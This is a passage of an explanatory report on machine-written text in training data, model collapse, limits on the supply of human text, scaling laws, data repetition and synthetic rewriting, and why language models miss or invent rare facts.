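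These figures don't measure the share of machine-written text in a finished corpus. Dolma 3 used 104 snapshots, most of them older than ChatGPT. The latest were from the end of 2024, when Visokay and colleagues' trend implies a share of about 11%. Filters then remove some kinds of machine-written text and may favour others. Olmo 3's classifier was trained partly on conversations with chatbots, so it may give a fluent machine-written page a high score. A corpus made only from 2026 snapshots would contain much more machine-written text than Dolma 3.

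### How rare things vanish

Machine-written text could harm a model even if every sentence were fluent. The harm researchers fear most is *model collapse*. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the idea famous, and defined it as a process in which the output of each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. Models first lose rare content, and later produce a narrow range of text that bears little resemblance to the original.

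A small example shows why rare content disappears first. In a corpus of 100 documents, fifty are about football, and each of the other fifty is about a different subject, such as lime bricks, Fijian law or beekeeping. A model learns these frequencies perfectly. It then writes 100 new documents, which become the only training data for the next model.

Each new document has a 1% chance of being about lime bricks. The chance that none of the 100 is about them is

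0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

So after one generation the model has lost, on average, about 18 of the 50 rare subjects by chance. Football is safe, since the chance that all 100 documents miss it is effectively zero. A lost subject can't return, because the next model's training data doesn't include it and the model gives it a probability of zero. A subject that survives may appear in one document or in three, and the same random sampling could eliminate it in the next generation.

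| Generation | Rare subjects left, on average |
|---|---|
| Original corpus | 50 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 24 |
| 5 | 14 |
| 10 | 8 |

A bigger corpus doesn't remove this risk for the rarest items. Anything that appears once in a million documents has the same 37% chance of being absent from the next million. But a moderately rare subject starts with more copies in a bigger corpus, and a subject with 1,000 copies is very unlikely to vanish quickly.

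Real models add two more errors to random sampling error. A model may be unable to represent the true pattern in its data, and the training procedure may produce a poor approximation of that pattern. These errors can also cause a model to generate content that was never in the original data. Generation settings that favour a model's most probable words remove rare content even faster.

Shumailov and colleagues tested the process on OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters. They first trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. They then had it write a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated these steps. Later models performed worse on real text. They wrote more and more text to which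 the first model gave a high probability, along with some that the first model would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, the damage was minor.

That last result got less attention than the first. The abstract's warning was about "indiscriminate use of model-generated content", and only the setting with no original data showed serious harm. The model was also tiny by present standards. It generated text by searching for high-probability sequences, which makes a loss of variety more likely from the start.

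### Replacing old data or adding to it

The result in the football example depended on throwing away the original 100 documents. If the developer keeps them and adds each generation's output to the pile, the original document on lime bricks is still there after ten generations. The expected share of documents about lime bricks stays at 1%, although chance may push the actual share up or down.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the earlier data or was added to it to train the next model. The error on held-out stories rose from generation to generation when the new stories replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it.

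Accumulation also gives each model more training data, which could explain the difference by itself. To test this, the team ran a control in which the dataset grew at the same pace but consisted entirely of new synthetic text. The models still got worse, though more slowly. The protection evidently came from keeping the old data as well as from having more data.

The team also proved a version of the result for a simple case, in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to data produced by the one before. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total after *n* generations is proportional to *n*. With accumulation, the newest batch is only 1/*i* of the data at generation *i*. It can shift the fitted line by only about that fraction, and because the error is squared, it contributes at most 1/*i*². The total can never exceed

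1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64.

In the control, all the data is synthetic but the amount grows. The terms are 1/*i*, and their sum grows without limit but very slowly. The table sets the error that one generation adds under replacement to 1.

| Training data at each generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest output, fixed size | 10 | 100 |
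| Only the latest output, growing in size | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All original data plus all output so far | At most 1.55 | At most 1.64 |

A model can lose rare features even when its error stays bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated their experiment with small models that generate pictures of faces, accumulation preserved broad features such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. The error also rose slowly, unlike in the text experiments. A bounded error may also be larger than it needs to be. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites earlier work in which accumulating too much synthetic data left the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

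A less comforting result came from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, who argued that a training set with as little as 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as the set grows. They too studied a simple model that fits straight-line relationships, with a fixed proportion of its examples coming from a source that gives systematically different answers. Given enough data, they showed, the extra error settles at approximately

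(synthetic share)² × (mismatch between synthetic and real answers).

Adding more data in the same proportions can't reduce this amount, so it is a floor on the error. "Collapse" here means only that progress stops at the floor, which may be very low. At a 1% share, the floor is 0.01² = 0.0001, or one ten-thousandth of the error from training on synthetic data alone, which seems too small to matter much. At 25%, roughly the share of pages in Visokay and colleagues' estimate, it is about one-sixteenth, which could matter if machine-written text were badly wrong.

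Dohmatob and colleagues count as synthetic any data whose distribution differs from that of the data used to test the model. By that standard, much human writing on the web would also qualify, since forum arguments and advertisements differ from the careful answers that developers want. Their result applies when the mismatch stays fixed and nobody removes the bad examples. Changing the weights given to real and synthetic data helps only if it removes nearly all the synthetic data. They also found the effect in small language models trained on stories, so it isn't only a mathematical result.

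These papers seem to contradict one another partly because they define "collapse" differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions, ranging from any increase in error to error that grows forever. In one of their examples, a face-generating model's error doubled over five generations and then levelled off. The researchers who ran that experiment reported a collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped rising.

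Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation experiments, and these co-authors think the popular fear is overblown. They note that in the simplest version of the process, the number of generations before only a single repeated item is left is proportional to the amount of data. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset. But rare items start disappearing in the first generation, as the football example showed, so this calculation is reassuring only about total collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that, and forecast that overall error won't rise catastrophically but some rare content will be lost. They don't know how much or how fast.

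Later theory has narrowed the disagreement without ending it. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that when data accumulates, models can stay accurate even as the human share shrinks towards zero, if some standard mathematical assumptions hold and each generation has enough samples. Without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast, although the examples that show this are artificial. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), however, argues that adding a small, fixed proportion of human data isn't enough, and that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied.

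### Which conditions match real training

Pages from before ChatGPT remain in Common Crawl's archive, and large AI companies hold their own older collections, so nobody discards old data in pretraining, as the replacement experiments do. Accumulation is much closer to practice, though it isn't exact, because developers train on a selection of the accumulated data. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the error seems to stabilise with such a selection too, but as of early 2025 nobody had proved that it must.

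Most collapse experiments also leave out filtering by developers and the public. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for five versions of a product description posts only the best one. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) works out conditions under which a model trained repeatedly on a mixture of real and synthetic data gets better, and notes that this kind of informal selection suppresses poor output. Filtering can remove bad documents about lime bricks, but it can't add information about them if no document mentions them.

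Developers who produce synthetic data on purpose can avoid that problem by starting from human documents. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) examines a method in which a model rewrites a web page in another form, such as a tutorial. The facts come from the page, so a rare subject survives as long as the source pages cover it. Models trained on rewritten text are unlikely to owe their good scores to widespread copying of test questions that the rewriting model had memorised. The researchers checked for ten-word sequences shared with their tests and found them, in the worst case, in 5,991 of about 10.5 million documents, or 0.057%.

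This is very different from a chain of models that learn only from each other's freely generated text. Olmo 3 got more than half the tokens in its second training stage from synthetic data and improved. How the benefits change with scale is less clear. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) cites earlier researchers who called the scaling behaviour of such training "mysterious".

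Little evidence supports the claim that AI progress must stall because models will be trained on their own output. There is better evidence for a gradual loss of variety. Dolezal and colleagues found that as the share of AI text on the web rose, pages became more alike in meaning and more positive in tone. They did not find statistically significant evidence that factual accuracy or variety of style had fallen, although most American adults in their survey believed that AI text caused all four changes.

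Machine-written text is most likely to affect what models learn about facts that are both rare and recent. A developer can use old web snapshots for the history of Bengaluru's lakes up to 2022. But if a town changes its building rules in 2026, there may be one page about the change by a local official and a dozen machine-written pages that repeat the old rules. The official's page still enters the corpus if the crawler finds it, but the wrong answer appears more often than the right one. Machine-written text is also most common on less prominent sites, where much local and specialist information first appears. It is much less common on government and university sites, which carry many of the most important facts.

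Removing every page that a detector flags would be a poor remedy, because detectors don't measure whether a page contains anything new. He and Govindan found plumbing contractors among the businesses that publish machine-written sites. One plumber may have posted a chatbot's answer to a single prompt, which adds nothing the model didn't already contain. Another may have dictated notes on an unusual repair and had a chatbot tidy them up. A detector could flag both pages, even though only the second would give a future model new information about plumbing.

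## Is there enough text left, and how much does a shortage cost?

The supply of human text is finite, and developers have used more of it every year. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens. They forecast that if trends continued, developers would train a single model on all of it between 2026 and 2032.

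### How large the stock is

The team, most of them at the research group Epoch AI, started from the size of Google's index, which they estimated at 250 billion pages. The average page in Common Crawl holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

All three inputs are uncertain, and the page count alone could range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues therefore simulated many combinations of values and got a median of 510 trillion tokens.

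They then made two adjustments. Earlier filtering experiments suggested that developers can use only 10% to 40% of web text without making their models noticeably worse. On the other hand, developers can train on the same text several times, which the team valued at two to five times as much data. With values near the middle of both ranges,

510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 300 trillion.

The well-known figure therefore includes repetition, and the distinct text behind it is only about 100 trillion tokens. The team's 90% range for the adjusted stock is 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens.

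The date comes from comparing this stock with demand. The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 58 trillion in 2026 and 330 trillion in 2028, the team's median estimate for when developers will have used the whole stock. Many companies use up text sooner because they "overtrain", meaning they train a smaller model on more text than would be most efficient, since a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. The stock would last until 2027 if they overtrained by a factor of five, and only until 2025 if they did so by a factor of 100.

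In 2022 an earlier version of the forecast, by the same group, wrongly predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The group had counted only about 10 trillion tokens of it. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than curated collections of books and papers, which raised the estimated stock of good text several times over.

With demand growing this fast, even a huge new supply would delay a shortage only briefly. Closed social platforms and messaging apps each hold roughly a quadrillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues calculate that using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, even if privacy law allowed it. Paying people to write is also impractical. Ten million people typing eight hours a day could produce 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

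### Training sets in 2026

The training sets that developers have disclosed are smaller than the trend implies. *Motif 3* (2026), an August technical report, gives a figure of 12.5 trillion tokens. Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, describes a small model trained on 1.02 trillion tokens. That is roughly a twelfth of the median for the comparison models with disclosed figures, which puts the median at about 12 trillion. Tramel (2026), in *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, a lecture by an Nvidia researcher, charts several dozen models on a scale that ends at 40 trillion. Inkling's 45 trillion tokens include images, audio and video.

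None of these is close to 300 trillion. But the companies with the strongest models seldom publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders can't check whether the forecast is holding up so far. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a faster growth rate of 3.7-fold a year, which would make the date earlier.

There is less doubt that supply is growing more slowly than demand. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by 3% while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold. In November 2026 a panel of experts convened by Stanford University concluded that developers were running short of new, high-quality data (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*).

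### What a shortage costs in the scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data it was trained on. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The team, at Google's DeepMind, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and fitted their errors with

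L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

- L is the loss, the average error per token on text the model hasn't seen. It is the same error as in the kettle example.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, each used once.
- E is the part of the error that no model can remove, because people's next words are never fully predictable.
- A/N^α is the error that comes from the model being too small, and B/D^β is the error that comes from having too little data. A, B, α and β are constants that the team chose to fit the results.

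The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The team also trained the Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For that model the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Halving the data would raise the loss by only about 0.035, but small differences in loss can go with large differences in skill. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, used the same computing power as Chinchilla but had four times the parameters and about a quarter of the data. Gopher's loss is only about 0.05 higher according to the formula, yet Gopher scored 60.0% on a broad set of exam questions and Chinchilla scored 67.6%.

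A developer who is short of text but has plenty of computing power can train a larger model. The formula puts a limit on how much this helps. With unlimited parameters, the model-size term falls from 0.083 to zero. The loss then stays the same if the data term rises from 0.163 to 0.247, which allows the developer to cut the data by a factor of

(0.247 ÷ 0.163)^(1/0.28) ≈ 4.4.

So an infinitely large model would still need about 320 billion tokens to match Chinchilla.

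The exact factor depends on constants that turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results from a published plot and refitted the formula. They found that the original paper had rounded β too coarsely and that its fitting program had stopped too early.

| Constants | α | β | Cut in data with unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
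| As published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 4.4-fold |
| As published, before rounding | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 5.2-fold |
| Re-estimated by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.4-fold |

With any of these constants, a larger model can make up for a good deal of missing data, but adding more size soon stops helping. Villalobos and colleagues reach a similar result for the whole stock of 300 trillion tokens. If developers kept using the same tokens and only enlarged their models, they would gain as much as they would from 100 times more computing power, and then progress from larger models would level off. The formula describes training in which a model reads each token once, but developers with spare computing power can train differently.

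### Reading the same text several times

The obvious alternative is to repeat the data. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes over a corpus were nearly as good as the same amount of new text. Gains continued to about 16 passes and ended at about 40, according to the summary in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026). They described this with a formula for "effective data":

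effective data = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))).

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. If R* is 15, for illustration, four passes are worth one pass over about 3.7 times as much distinct text, sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much.

A model that sees the same pages too often starts to memorise them and gets worse at predicting new text. This formula doesn't account for that, since it treats an extra pass as useless at worst. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models and added a penalty that grows with the number of repeats and with the ratio of parameters to distinct tokens. With 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed amount of computing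 power, the Chinchilla formula recommends a model of 700 million parameters and ten passes, while theirs recommends 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. When they trained both models, the larger one had a perplexity of 17.7 and the smaller one 20.4 (lower is better).

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the value of repeats by comparing training runs that repeated data with runs on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the average repeated token was worth half a new one after about five passes, and with 300 tokens per parameter, after about ten. At the lower ratio, five passes are therefore worth about 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times the distinct text, which fits the allowance for repetition in the 300 trillion figure. Models did worse when one slice of the data was repeated several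 times in a row than when the repeats were spread out.

Lovelace and colleagues, like Chai and Xiong, used models with at most about two billion parameters, and the largest model Muennighoff and colleagues trained had about nine billion. Repeating data may do more harm in today's largest models, because most have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token goes through only some of the model's parts. Each part is therefore trained on fewer distinct tokens. Tramel reports that practitioners find more than about two passes over the data especially harmful in these models.

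### Spending computing power instead of data

Kim and colleagues asked how well a developer could do with unlimited computing power but only 200 million tokens of text. Under standard training, the loss began to rise when they used too many parameters or made too many passes over the text. They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, a setting that discourages memorising by keeping a model's parameters small. For their largest models, the best value was 30 times the usual one. They also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, which helped because each model had learned somewhat different patterns.

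An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as standard training would on 3.75 times as much data. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size raised that factor to 5.17. The standard training already used a tuned model size and number of passes over the data, so these gains are in addition to those from tuning. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but a single 300-million-parameter model trained partly on text written by an ensemble of eight kept 83% of that ensemble's improvement.

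The data saving was larger in an experiment on mathematics. Kim and colleagues further trained an existing three-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained in the default way on the full 73 billion tokens. Part of that gain came from replacing poor default settings. In March 2026, qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* reported a tenfold data saving in ordinary pretraining, using an ensemble with a total of 18 billion parameters trained on 100 million tokens.

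Nobody has shown that these factors hold at trillions of tokens. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and found no sign that the advantage was shrinking. If a factor of five held at that larger scale, it would delay a shortage by about two years at the growth rate Villalobos and colleagues assumed. Developers have had little reason to look for such savings while new text was cheap.

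### Rewriting text to make more of it

Developers can also get more training text by having a model rewrite web pages. In one experiment cited in Tramel's lecture, 85 billion tokens of rephrased text trained a model about as well as 300 billion tokens of original web text. In another, a model trained on 23.2 billion tokens from the BeyondWeb dataset was as accurate as one trained on 180 billion tokens from RedPajama, an open web corpus.

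Rewriting takes little computing power because a small model can do it. BeyondWeb found that a three-billion-parameter model produced text as useful as an eight-billion-parameter model did. Producing the text took 13% as much computing power as training on it, so the whole process needed about a seventh of the computing power of the RedPajama run. The variety of the rewrites matters more than their volume. For Kimi K2, training once on each of ten different rewrites worked at least as well as training ten times on one rewrite.

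Some of the sevenfold saving on RedPajama comes from clearer pages and better selection, because RedPajama contains a lot of poor text, so the result doesn't mean that rewriting turns 100 trillion tokens into 700 trillion. The experiments also measure how fast a model reaches a given score, not how good it can eventually become. Models trained on one-third rephrased and two-thirds original text learned five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone, but training on purely synthetic text worked no better than training on web text. Rewriting also adds no new facts, since the facts in rewritten text come from human pages, but it gives a model more chances to learn them.

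### The comparison with people

People seem to need far less text than models do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million tokens by adulthood. Patel puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the gap close to a million-fold. A million-fold gap would require a training set of 200 trillion tokens, more than any developer has disclosed. The gap would also be much smaller if the person's count included sensory input, which Patel thinks would raise that count to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens.

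| What the comparison includes | Person by adulthood | Model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only, with the training set Patel's ratio implies | 200 million tokens | 200 trillion | 1,000,000 |
| Words only, with Motif 3's training set | 200 million tokens | 12.5 trillion | about 60,000 |
| Words and senses, with Inkling's text, images, audio and video | about 100 billion tokens | 45 trillion | 450 |

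A fair measure of sample efficiency would compare how much data people and language models need to reach the same skill, and none of these ratios does that. No adult has learned all the law, medicine and programming in several languages that a model's training data covers, but most adults can cook a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, which a language model hasn't learned from trillions of tokens.

Patel doesn't think the senses explain the gap, because people who are born blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes the same argument, though it notes that such people often do worse on language tasks. This is good evidence that no single sense supplies most of human intelligence, but weaker evidence that the senses together don't explain the gap, since a blind child still hears, touches and moves around. Children can also choose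 what to look at and ask about, which in theory could make learning far faster. The same essay casts doubt on this explanation, because what children choose to explore doesn't look especially informative.

Others reply that people don't start from nothing, because evolution shaped their brains. Patel answers that the genome is too small to contain what a model learns. Its three billion letters hold about 750 megabytes, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. So evolution can't have stored a large body of facts there, but it could have supplied a good way of learning and some useful expectations about the world. Such expectations, whether inherited or learned in childhood, save a lot of practice. When Dubey and colleagues (2018) disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players couldn't recognise ladders or enemies, players' finishing time rose from under two minutes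 to over twenty.

Brain size is another possible explanation. Patel compares the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections with about 5 trillion parameters in a leading model, and uses the Chinchilla formula to argue that even unlimited size would reduce the data needed only about tenfold. The published constants give 8.5-fold for a model that splits computing power optimally between size and data, so the arithmetic is about right. But those constants are specific to one training recipe, and Kim and colleagues improved on it. Their gains and those of qlabs.sh would explain a substantial part of a 450-fold difference, but very little of a 60,000-fold one.

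The dispute is hardest to settle for a model that has already been trained. Such a model can often use an unfamiliar programming library after reading the manual once in its prompt, about as quickly as a person could. On one view, pretraining is equivalent to evolution and childhood combined, so the fair comparison with people starts afterwards. Patel objects that developers still hire hundreds of experts to write examples for each new skill, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. Patel's evidence is largely job advertisements from companies that supply training data. These show how much data developers find worth buying, which may be much more than a model needs. Unlike a person, though, a model loses what it learned from a prompt when the conversation ends, unless someone stores it or trains the model on it.

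For common office work, Patel accepts that the inefficiency hardly matters, because a developer pays for training once and then runs the model in billions of sessions. It matters more where little text exists. A child in Fiji who hears 2,000 words an hour hears 15 million in less than two years, about the number of Fijian tokens in a Common Crawl snapshot. A developer can afford to use the methods that stretch data fivefold or tenfold on a corpus that small. They would help a model learn the language from the existing pages, but they would not supply a rule of Fijian land law that appears on none of them.

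## Can a model know or work out what its training data never states?

Whether a model could work out a missing rule of Fijian land law depends on the rule. If the rule gives people 28 days to appeal against a decision, the model has to read the number somewhere, because nothing in the rest of the law implies 28 rather than 30 or 42. But if the rule is that a tenant can't sell the landlord's land, a model that has read about property law elsewhere could probably guess it correctly.

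An *arbitrary fact* is one that no pattern in other facts reveals. A stranger's birthday is the usual example, since reading a million other birthdays doesn't help anyone guess it. A *regularity* is a pattern that also covers new cases, as addition does. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to pair two ten-digit numbers, far more than the number of tokens in any corpus, so a model that reliably adds such numbers must have learned a method rather than memorized the answers.

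A model can often learn regularities that its training data never states, but it can rarely learn arbitrary facts that are missing from the data. Much practical knowledge mixes the two. For example, a plumber's trick for freeing a stuck valve depends partly on how metal and water behave, and partly on how one manufacturer happened to design the valve.

### How likely is a fact to be missing?

Suppose a share *p* of all documents mention a fact, and a corpus consists of *n* documents drawn at random. Each document fails to mention the fact with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them fail to is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small, 1 − *p* is almost exactly e^(−*p*), which gives

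chance that the fact is missing ≈ e^(−*pn*).

The exponent *pn* is the expected number of documents that mention the fact. In the example of 100 documents with one on lime bricks, *pn* was 1, and e^(−1) is the same 37%. The table applies the formula to the 3.15 billion documents in Dolma 3's final mix.

| Share of documents that mention the fact | Expected mentions | Chance that the fact is missing |
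|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 31.5 | about 2 in 100 trillion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3.15 | 4.3% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.315 | 73% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.0315 | 97% |

A corpus ten times as large would move each fact up one row. It would then include most facts in the third row but few in the fourth. A real corpus is also more likely than a random sample to miss a fact entirely. If the only three pages about a repair are on one site that blocks crawlers, the corpus misses all three. And if nobody has published the fact, *p* is zero and more crawling won't help.

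A method devised by Alan Turing and published by I. J. Good in 1953 estimates how often facts missing from a corpus would come up, even though nobody can list those facts. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once. The Good–Turing method estimates a 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20% chance that the next birthday statement will be about somebody whose birthday the corpus doesn't give.

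This follows from the formula above. An item with share *p* appears exactly once in *n* draws with a probability of about *pn* × e^(−*pn*). Summing this over all items and dividing by *n* gives the expected fraction of draws whose item appears only once, which is the sum of *p* × e^(−*pn*). The chance that the next draw is new is the same sum, because each item contributes its chance of coming next, *p*, times its chance of having been absent so far, e^(−*pn*).

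### Why missing facts lead to false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2023) used this estimate in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* to predict how often a pretrained model will make up arbitrary facts. Their proof assumes that the model is calibrated, which roughly means that things it gives a 70% probability turn out to be true about 70% of the time. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because poorly calibrated probabilities raise the prediction error. If 20% of new birthday statements concern people who are absent from the corpus, about 20% of the birthday statements a calibrated model writes will be of that kind. The model has no information about which of 365 dates is right, so nearly all of these statements will be wrong, even if every sentence in the training data was true.

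Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They begin with a test of their own. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January on three attempts. The right date is in autumn. For arbitrary facts, they proved that with at least 99% probability

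error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

- *s* is the singleton rate, the fraction of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer.
- *W* is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, which is 364 for a birthday.
- *N* is the number of training examples.
- δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated.

With a singleton rate of 20%, a million examples and perfect calibration, the formula gives a minimum error rate of only 7.7%. With 100 million examples the minimum is 18%, close to the 20% that people usually quote. The facts that appear once needn't be the ones the model gets wrong. Kalai and colleagues also showed that a well-designed learner can keep its error rate close to *s*. It could do this by remembering every birthday it has read and getting only the others wrong. The formula uses one-off facts because they indicate how many facts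 are missing from the data altogether.

Kalai and Vempala's theorem is narrower than people often assume. They found no statistical reason for a model to err on facts that appear more than once in its training data, or on systematic ones such as arithmetic. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of their bound is uninformative once the corpus is large relative to the number of plausible statements it omits, though a further assumption fixes this.

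A model can also avoid the errors by giving up calibration and saying "I don't know". Post-training can in principle teach it to do this, but developers compete on tests that discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, so a model that always guessed would outscore an equally knowledgeable one that didn't. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and deducting nine points for a wrong answer. At 90% confidence, a guess is then worth an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points, the same as no answer. This wouldn't teach the model the missing facts, but it would make the gaps in its knowledge less harmful.

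### Facts that a model has read but not learned

A model can fail to learn a fact that its training data states. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took thousands of quiz questions, such as where Dante was born, and counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each question. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and over 55% when there were 10,000. The counts are rough, since only about 60% of the documents in a sample they checked contained anything useful for the question.

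To check that rare questions weren't simply harder, the team trained a smaller model on the C4 corpus, then deleted every document relevant to a set of questions and trained it again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those with few, most of which the first model had already got wrong. People given the background text were most accurate on the rare questions.

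Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from BLOOM's results and estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts, about 200 times Patel's figure for a leading model in 2026. Their forecast rests on one family of models from 2022, but later work supports the pattern behind it. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that recall in 16 models rises along an S-shaped curve with model size and with how common the topic is. This evidence is correlational, and because the models' training data is secret, the study estimated how common each topic was from counts of scholarly works. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, also concludes that failures on rare knowledge persist while average performance improves.

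Researchers can now trace a model's knowledge to its training data more exactly, because the Allen Institute publishes the data for its models. *LUMOS* (2026) searches the whole corpus behind OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and builds a test set from names that appear in it exactly once. *MAPLE* (2026) checks that a sentence in the same corpus states each fact it asks about, and warns that a model may still store such a fact weakly or not at all. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without web search to tell whether documents were missing from the training data or the model had failed to learn from them. The model's developers decided to train it on broad factual knowledge and let it look up rare and recent facts. A search engine needs only one good page, so it makes up for much of the difficulty of learning rare facts, but it can't find a fact that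 no page states.

The way people write about a fact matters, as well as how often they mention it. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 36 scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports that were too new to be in OLMo 2's training data. They used another model to restate each one as a textbook chapter, a blog post, and a set of questions and answers. They then continued OLMo 2's pretraining on different versions, keeping the number of tokens equal, and tested it with multiple-choice questions. Some questions asked for facts stated in the document, and others required inferring something from those facts.

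| Text used in further training | Stated facts | Inferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original documents, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases of each | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and restatements | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Restatements only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Repeating the originals had almost no effect on inference, while restating them raised accuracy by nearly ten percentage points. Part of the gain may come from explanations that the restating model added, but the restatements contained the exact answers less often than the originals did. The 32-billion-parameter model benefited more than the smaller ones, and the one-billion-parameter model hardly benefited. People have restated well-known ideas in thousands of tutorials and forum threads, which probably helps explain why models handle them much better than ideas that appear in a single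 report.

### Learning a rule well enough to apply it

Language models seem to solve mathematical problems using procedures learned from their training data, rather than by recalling stated answers. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) estimated how strongly each of five million pretraining documents influenced two models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The answers to the factual questions often appeared in the 500 or so most influential documents, but the answers to the mathematical questions didn't. A document that influenced one mathematical problem also tended to influence others of the same type, as one would expect if the model had learned a procedure from it.

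Learning a procedure also takes examples, and a model with too few relies on shortcuts. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, tracked how models learn to say which of two countries is larger. Early in training, small models chose whichever country they had read about more often. A model doing this would say that Brazil is smaller than France, which OLMo 2's corpus mentions about three times as often. Later, the small models favoured whichever country came first or last in the question, and finally they compared the areas. They reached this last stage when worked comparisons made up 0.1% of the training text, but not when they made up 0.01%. At the end of training, the small models still had a weaker preference for the more familiar country. OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter model went through the same stages when trained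 on ordinary text.

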